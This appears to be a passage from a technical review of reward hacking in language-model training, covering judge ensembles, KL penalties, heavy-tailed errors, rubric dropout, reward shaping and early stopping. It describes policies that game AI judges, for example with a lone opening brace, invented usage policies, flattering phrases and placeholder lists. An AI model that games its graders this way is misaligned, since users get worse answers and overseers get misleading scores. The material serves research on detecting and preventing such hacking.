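Judges that disagree give a warning that at least one of them is wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why agreement gives no matching reassurance. They assume that the judges' scores are on a common scale and that each score is the sum of the answer's true quality, a constant for that judge and prompt, and an error that depends on the answer. The constant doesn't matter for choosing between answers to one prompt. In the simplest case, the error has two independent parts: c, which all judges share, and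 u, which is particular to each judge. For m judges,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/m

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (m − 1)/m

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The shared error c appears only in the first formula. Five judges with large individual errors and no shared error will disagree a lot but have a fairly reliable average, while five with the same blind spot will agree closely and be wrong together.

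Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds 0.2 to any answer with a confident tone. The scores would look the same if confident answers really were 0.2 better and the judges made no such error. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as known answers. This also explains why Coste and colleagues' variance penalty could stop a policy from exploiting one faulty proxy, but would not have stopped the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every member of the ensemble.

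*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, for several kinds of harmful behaviour, judges labelling answers as harmful or harmless were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with human labels.

The main theorem concerns best-of-n sampling. It assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution, a condition called *sub-Gaussian*. If an ensemble picks the highest-scoring of n answers, its average score overstates that answer's quality by an expected amount of at most

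√(2v ln n)

plus the average of the judges' constants for the prompt. Here v bounds the spread of the average error, and for normally distributed errors it can be set to the variance from the formula at the start of this section. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the n answers, is at most twice this square root.

The bound stays the same if v falls and ln n rises by the same factor, so we can use it to estimate how many more samples an ensemble allows. If a single judge with v = s² is acceptable up to 64 samples, five judges with independent errors (v = 0.20 s²) reach the same bound at 64⁵, or about a billion samples. If their errors correlate at 0.6 (v = 0.68 s²), they reach it at about 450 samples. The KL divergence limit rises from 3.2 nats to 19.8 with independent errors, but only to 5.1 with correlated errors. These figures compare upper bounds, so actual losses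 could be much smaller.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary policy training. It extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has found so far. A policy that has learned to exploit the judges violates this condition because they overrate its new answers.

In their own tests, Afrin and Shihab found that real judges overlapped considerably. One panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. The full panel picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of its picks less. No other rule for combining the judges' scores, including taking the minimum, picked correct answers clearly more often than the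 mean. But the model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find.

### Measuring diversity before training

An ensemble helps most against errors that only a minority of its members make. A developer can check for shared errors before training, by comparing the judges' mistakes rather than their scores. Two good judges will agree on most answers because both are right.

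Comparing one judge with several requires a source of correct verdicts. A single reference judge isn't ideal, because its mistakes look like errors shared by all the training judges. If it underrates an answer, they all appear to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors would remove this distortion. For mathematics, one of the two could be an exact answer key. For open-ended prompts, independent references are hard to find, and even judges that differ may not help much. Two reference models from different families ranked answers to such prompts with a correlation of −0.21, so at least one of them ranked the answers poorly.

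The test should also include optimized answers, because the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study disagreed on those. A developer can get some easily by taking the answer each judge scores highest among many samples, then having the other judges score it. If the others score it much lower, the judges have different weaknesses and combining them should help. If they all score it highly, someone has to check whether it is actually good.

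Trying known tricks on judges is another test that takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on their 14 kinds of response and found widely different acceptance rates. One fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the model it was fine-tuned from. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4 percent of problems. They trained policies only against single judges, but their exposure measure could also work for a jury, using the jury's acceptance rate.

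Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, 2 percent of them start with the same empty opener, and three judges err independently on different problems. The table gives the expected number of rewarded openers per step.

| Each judge accepts the opener | One judge | Majority of three | All three must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 60% of the time | 3.07 | 3.32 | 1.11 |

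With a majority vote, an uncommon weakness succeeds less often, but one that fools each judge more than half the time succeeds slightly more often. Requiring all three judges to accept reduces both rates. In the second row, this requirement brings the exposure below 1.92, the lowest level at which Lyu and colleagues saw a first exploit in their main runs. The reduction will be smaller if the judges tend to err on the same problems.

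Requiring unanimity also increases wrong rejections, so a developer should check for those separately. Yue and Vance recommend scoring the answers that the untrained policy gives most consistently and counting rejections by kind of question, which doesn't require labels. For Llama, 92 percent of the answers it gave in at least 31 of 32 samples were right. Their judges rejected 75 percent of such answers about former states, compared with 46 percent or less across all questions. The categories have to be narrow enough to show such differences. Among all questions about capitals, most of which concerned familiar countries, the judges rejected only 18 percent of Llama's consistent and correct answers, which hid the problem with former states.

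## Whether regularization delays the divergence

Adding judges makes a reward harder to exploit. A developer can also keep a single judge and constrain the training itself, which is called *regularization*. One kind penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Others leave out random parts of the reward, flatten its highest values or cap its components. Any of these might delay the point at which the judge's score and true quality diverge, or make the later decline in quality less steep. The practical test is whether regularization produces a better policy than stopping training sooner.

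### What a KL penalty permits

With a KL penalty of strength b, training maximises

average reward − b × KL divergence from the starting policy

To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. An answer y has reward r(y), probability π(y) under the trained policy and probability π₀(y) under the starting policy. Moving probability to y gains r(y) and costs b·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum no such move can help, so the gain minus the cost must be equal for all answers. Solving for π(y) gives

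π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The argument in *Chasing the Tail* about the highest-scoring answers starts from this result.

If one kind of answer earns g more reward than another, its odds grow by a factor of e^(g/b). Suppose the starting policy uses an exploit with odds of one in a million, and the exploit earns 0.5 more than an honest answer.

| Penalty b | Growth in the odds | Share of outputs using the exploit | KL divergence |
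|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 148 times | 0.015% | 0.001 nats |
| 0.05 | 22,000 times | 2% | 0.2 nats |
| 0.04 | 268,000 times | 21% | 2.4 nats |
| 0.03 | 17 million times | 95% | 12.8 nats |

The exploit takes half of all outputs at b = 0.036, and a modest increase in b makes it rare while a modest decrease makes it dominant. A developer who doesn't know the exploit's odds or its extra reward can't tell whether a given penalty is strong enough to suppress it. A very strong penalty would be safe, but it would also hold back honest improvement. When an honest answer earns 0.1 more reward than its rivals, training multiplies its odds against them by 7.4 at b = 0.05 but only by 2.7 at b = 0.10.

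These figures describe the end point of training, which a real run may never reach. In GRPO, the penalty is also weaker than its setting suggests, because the algorithm usually divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but not the penalty. If one answer in a group of 16 uses the exploit and the rest tie, the standard deviation is 0.12. A setting of 0.05 then acts roughly like b = 0.006 for that prompt.

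### Whether the penalty helps in practice

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in their experiments with learned reward models and found that it didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

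One reason may be that KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in what direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour while adding little KL, and that other changes increase KL without affecting either score. For example, if the starting policy ends one answer in a hundred with a flattering phrase, ending every answer that way adds only 4.6 nats.

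Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with an AI judge. They trained a Llama policy against their 14-billion-parameter judge, which scores without reasoning, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy overoptimized in much the same way at every weight. The weights cover a wide range, but the test involved only one policy model and one judge.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did find a benefit from a larger KL penalty in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO against a learned reward model. When they raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell, but the policy won a larger share of comparisons against its starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because Fu and colleagues compared policies after equal amounts of training rather than at equal KL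 divergence. After the same amount of training, a policy under a heavier penalty has moved less from its starting model, so it may not have reached the point where quality declines.

### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded scores

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward occasionally contains an enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They call the error *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its answers are no better than before.

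Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very rarely gives an answer with an extremely high score. If the starting policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³ and training raises it to 1/t, the average reward increases by at least 1, whatever t is.

| Size of error, t | Chance before | Chance after | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 nats |

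The larger the error, the less KL divergence the same gain requires. With normally distributed errors, it requires more. If their standard deviation is 1, the same change takes about 5 nats for t = 10 and 50 nats for t = 100. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

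They then looked at the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring token strings also found none that a policy could exploit while keeping KL divergence low. Using the best string in 1 percent of outputs would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

The catastrophic case can't arise with a typical AI judge, because its scores are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no single answer can add much to the average, so the policy has to change many answers. By Pinsker's inequality, raising the average reward by g then takes at least 2g² nats of KL divergence, or 0.18 nats for a rise of 0.3. Rentschler and Roberts' reward, the logarithm of the judge's probability, has no lower limit but can't exceed zero. The bound has to apply to each answer, however. Kwa and colleagues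 show that if a developer caps only the average, the policy can still reach the cap through rare, enormous scores.

Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to avoid huge losses because its rewards are clipped. A medical rubric that deducts only two points for a fatal dosing error has the same flaw.

Ordinary overoptimization can still occur when scores are bounded. The exploit in the first table became dominant with an extra reward of only 0.5. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors depended on quality, so that answers with large scoring errors also tended to be bad. This is often true of AI judges' errors. For example, the invented usage policies in Liu and colleagues' study earned high scores by replacing the answer. Heavy tails therefore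 explain few of AI judges' failures, and their absence offers little protection.

### Leaving out random criteria

*Rubric Dropout*, from Scale AI, tries to make rubric rewards harder to exploit by removing a random 30 or 50 percent of each prompt's criteria at each training step. The reward was computed from the remaining criteria, with at least three always kept. The judge still graded the whole rubric in one call, so the method needed no extra requests. All 16 answers to a prompt shared the same subset, because GRPO compares them with each other and an answer shouldn't score lower just because its criteria were harder. Evaluations used the full rubric.

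The name comes from a method that switches off random units in a neural network during training, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Suppose answer A leads its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and answer B leads by 1 point on each of four criteria, so both lead by 4 on the full rubric. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of removal at each step, both lead by 2 on average, but A's lead vanishes in half of the steps and B's in 1 of 16. The standard deviation of the lead is 2 for A and 1 for B.

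Since the average push is the same, the only way dropout can slow a trick aimed at one criterion is by making its reward noisier. The researchers offer this only as an intuition. If it is right, dropout should do little against a trick that wins credit on many criteria, such as the blanket claims of compliance in *OPD Before RL*, because that trick's lead resembles B's.

Without dropout, the 8B policy's medical reference score declined after about step 240. The next table gives the average reference score in percent over steps 400 to 600.

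| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the 8B policy, these late scores rose by up to 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 in science. But with 50 percent dropout, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, about a quarter less than the 21.5-point fall without dropout. All three science runs with this policy peaked near step 200, so dropout didn't delay the start of the decline in science.

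Dropout may do more than slow the policy down. The 8B policy with dropout was still ahead after two full passes through the data. When the training judge wrongly credited 40 percent of the medical criteria for both policies, the reference score was 31.3 percent with dropout and 28.5 percent without.

Without dropout, the late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit, which may partly explain the steep fall. With 50 percent dropout, the reference judge accepted 55.9 percent of the science criteria that asked for a comparison, compared with 41.9 percent without dropout. In medicine, the acceptance rate for communication criteria barely changed.

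The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, the 4B policy with 50 percent dropout in medicine. One run averaged 26.2, 3.0 points above the run without dropout, but the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout, so differences of one to three points could be due to chance. The 8B science result is more credible because both dropout rates produced a gain of more than 6 points.

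The researchers also tried five rates from 20 to 60 percent on the 8B medical policy. From the lowest rate to the highest, the late scores were 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7. They suspect that at 60 percent the remaining criteria no longer cover all aspects of quality. The runs are too noisy to tell from these scores which rate is best.

### Near-duplicates and reweighting

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. In one medical rubric on nursemaid's elbow, an injury common in small children, three criteria reward an answer for saying that the injury becomes rare after a certain age. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of removal at each step, all three disappear in only 12.5 percent of steps (0.5³). In the other steps, at least one still rewards the same sentence.

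*Block Dropout* removes such criteria as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears in 50 percent of steps. Before training, the researchers group criteria with similar wording, using a model that turns each text into a vector. In a check on saved science answers, ordinary dropout at a nominal 50 percent removed only about 20 percent of the variance in reward, because the remaining criteria carried much of the same information. The researchers estimate that dropping whole groups removes about 30 percent.

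In the main comparison, Block Dropout gave a higher late reference score than ordinary dropout in both subjects and for all three policy sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the 4B medical setting, where the researchers ran each method twice and compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and Block Dropout scored 25.1. Block Dropout's higher scores in all five other settings are better evidence than the size of any one gain.

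The researchers also tested the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers disagree. This makes some sense because GRPO can learn only from differences between answers. But disagreement is also greatest when a trick has spread to half of the answers, so the method may put extra weight on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. The late medical score was 27.0 percent, lower than with no intervention, and the training judge gave more wrong credit. The comparison rests on one run of a simplified version without the original's smoothing over time or balancing between categories of criteria.

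### Flattening high rewards

Learned reward models have no ceiling, so Fu and colleagues tried to limit extreme scores. Their method, Preference as Reward, subtracts the score of a reference answer from the starting model and applies a curve that flattens at both ends:

shaped reward = 1/(1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

An answer that ties with the reference gets a reward of 0.50. A lead of 3 points gets 0.95 and a lead of 6 gets 0.998, so the second 3 points add less than 0.05. Training therefore rewards improvement strongly while answers are mediocre and only weakly at high scores, where the researchers expect most of the hacking.

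After one pass through the training data with PPO, a Gemma2-2B policy trained on the raw reward wrote answers more than twice as long as the starting model's. After correction for length, it won 0.1 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons against the starting model. The policy trained on the shaped reward won 70.8 percent, and one trained on a reward rescaled between its running minimum and maximum won 67.0 percent. Win rates for four other methods ended at or near zero.

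Reward shaping did little to improve the best checkpoint. According to Fu and colleagues, its main advantage is that the win rate stays high for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. Shaping also mattered less for Qwen3-4B-Base, which did not collapse when trained on the raw reward.

For rubric training with GRPO, the benefit is probably smaller still, partly because rubric scores are already bounded. Fu and colleagues saw a smaller effect under GRPO. They think much of the benefit comes from steadying PPO's *critic*, a second network that predicts rewards, and GRPO has no critic. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores, which can undo the flattening, as with clamped labels. If half of a group's responses score 3 points above the reference and the other half score 6 above, the advantages are −1 and 1 with or without shaping.

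Shaping still changes the advantages in groups that also contain weak answers. For three answers with leads of 0, 3 and 6, the raw advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the shaped ones are −1.41, 0.60 and 0.80. Training then mostly discourages the weak answer, and it favors the extreme answer only slightly over the good one.

### Limits on each component

Many rewards combine several scores, such as accuracy, tone and brevity, and each can stop being useful at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that these points shift considerably when the scores correlate, so tuning each score separately can set the wrong limit.

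Their remedy sets a threshold for each reward component and adjusts the component's weight during training. In a simple version, the weight changes in proportion to the threshold minus the component's current average, so it falls when the average exceeds the threshold. For example, if tone has a threshold of 0.6 and an average of 0.8, a step size of 0.5 lowers its weight by 0.1.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies this method to a single learned reward model. The method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point while reaching a target reward. The solution has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the component's weight in place of 1/b. With one component, the method therefore amounts to a KL penalty whose strength adjusts until the score reaches the target.

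The target is hard to choose. For that experiment, the researchers trained policies without a KL penalty, plotted the proxy score against a gold model's score, repeated this several times and took the most cautious result. A developer who can do this already has a reference score and could use it directly to decide when to stop training. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a way to search for the thresholds during a single run.

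Thresholds can also set minimum levels that secondary objectives must reach while training maximises a primary one, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). This can stop a policy from giving up safety for helpfulness, but it doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the judge to meet the minimum.

An upper limit could suit rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy kept adding safety disclaimers, for example, and capping the credit for them would remove the incentive to do so. However, Moskovitz and colleagues used rule-based rewards, so their results don't show how such caps would work with an AI judge.

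### When to stop training

Several of these methods change scores late in training more than they change the peak score. In the medical test of dropout rates, the best checkpoints scored between 30.6 and 31.5 percent with dropout and 31.2 percent without it. In science, the 8B policy's best score rose from 67.5 to 69.8 percent, but this result also comes from single runs. Regularization may therefore add little for a developer who can find the best checkpoint, but it gives other developers some protection against training for too long.

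The training judge's score is a poor signal for when to stop training. A stronger judge from another model family is a better signal if it grades answers to prompts outside the training set. The self-internalization gap can help when such a judge is too expensive.

Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training when the shaped reward levels off, because the win rate was still high then in their experiments. This requires nothing extra, but it may not work for rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, the 8B medical policy without dropout averaged 98 percent of full marks on its training prompts over steps 400 to 600, well after its reference score had peaked.

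Developers can also set a KL budget in advance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends budgeting optimization against imperfect rewards and watching for signs that training should stop. The two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so a trial run with a small policy might supply a budget for a larger one. That budget would apply only to the same judge and training method. For best-of-n, the survey advises limiting the proxy reward's influence on the choice among candidates instead of searching harder.

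Checking with a reference judge can cost as much as grading with the training judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost 20 times as much per input token as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and 25 times as much per output token. The size of the science data set implies about 1,000 answers per training step, and checks came every 20 steps, so the training judge graded about 20,000 answers between checks. If the texts were equally long, grading 1,000 test answers with the reference judge at each check would roughly double the total grading bill.

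A developer can spend less on grading by saving checkpoints often and grading only some of them. For a run of 600 steps, grading every hundredth step takes six checks. If step 200 scores highest, eight more checks can cover the steps from 120 to 280 at intervals of 20. That makes 14 checks, compared with 30 for grading every 20th step of the whole run, though the method assumes that the score has a single peak. Saving checkpoints often matters most when the decline is steep, as with the 8B science score without dropout, which fell by about one point every 20 steps after its peak.

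The highest of many noisy checkpoint scores is partly luck, so a developer should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its quality on another. Small score differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. Stopping early also can't teach a policy what it never learned from a weak judge, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs.

Early stopping fails if the policy also fools the reference judge. With Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, the one that invented usage policies, a developer who chose a checkpoint by its reference score would have kept the last one, which was one of the worst for users.
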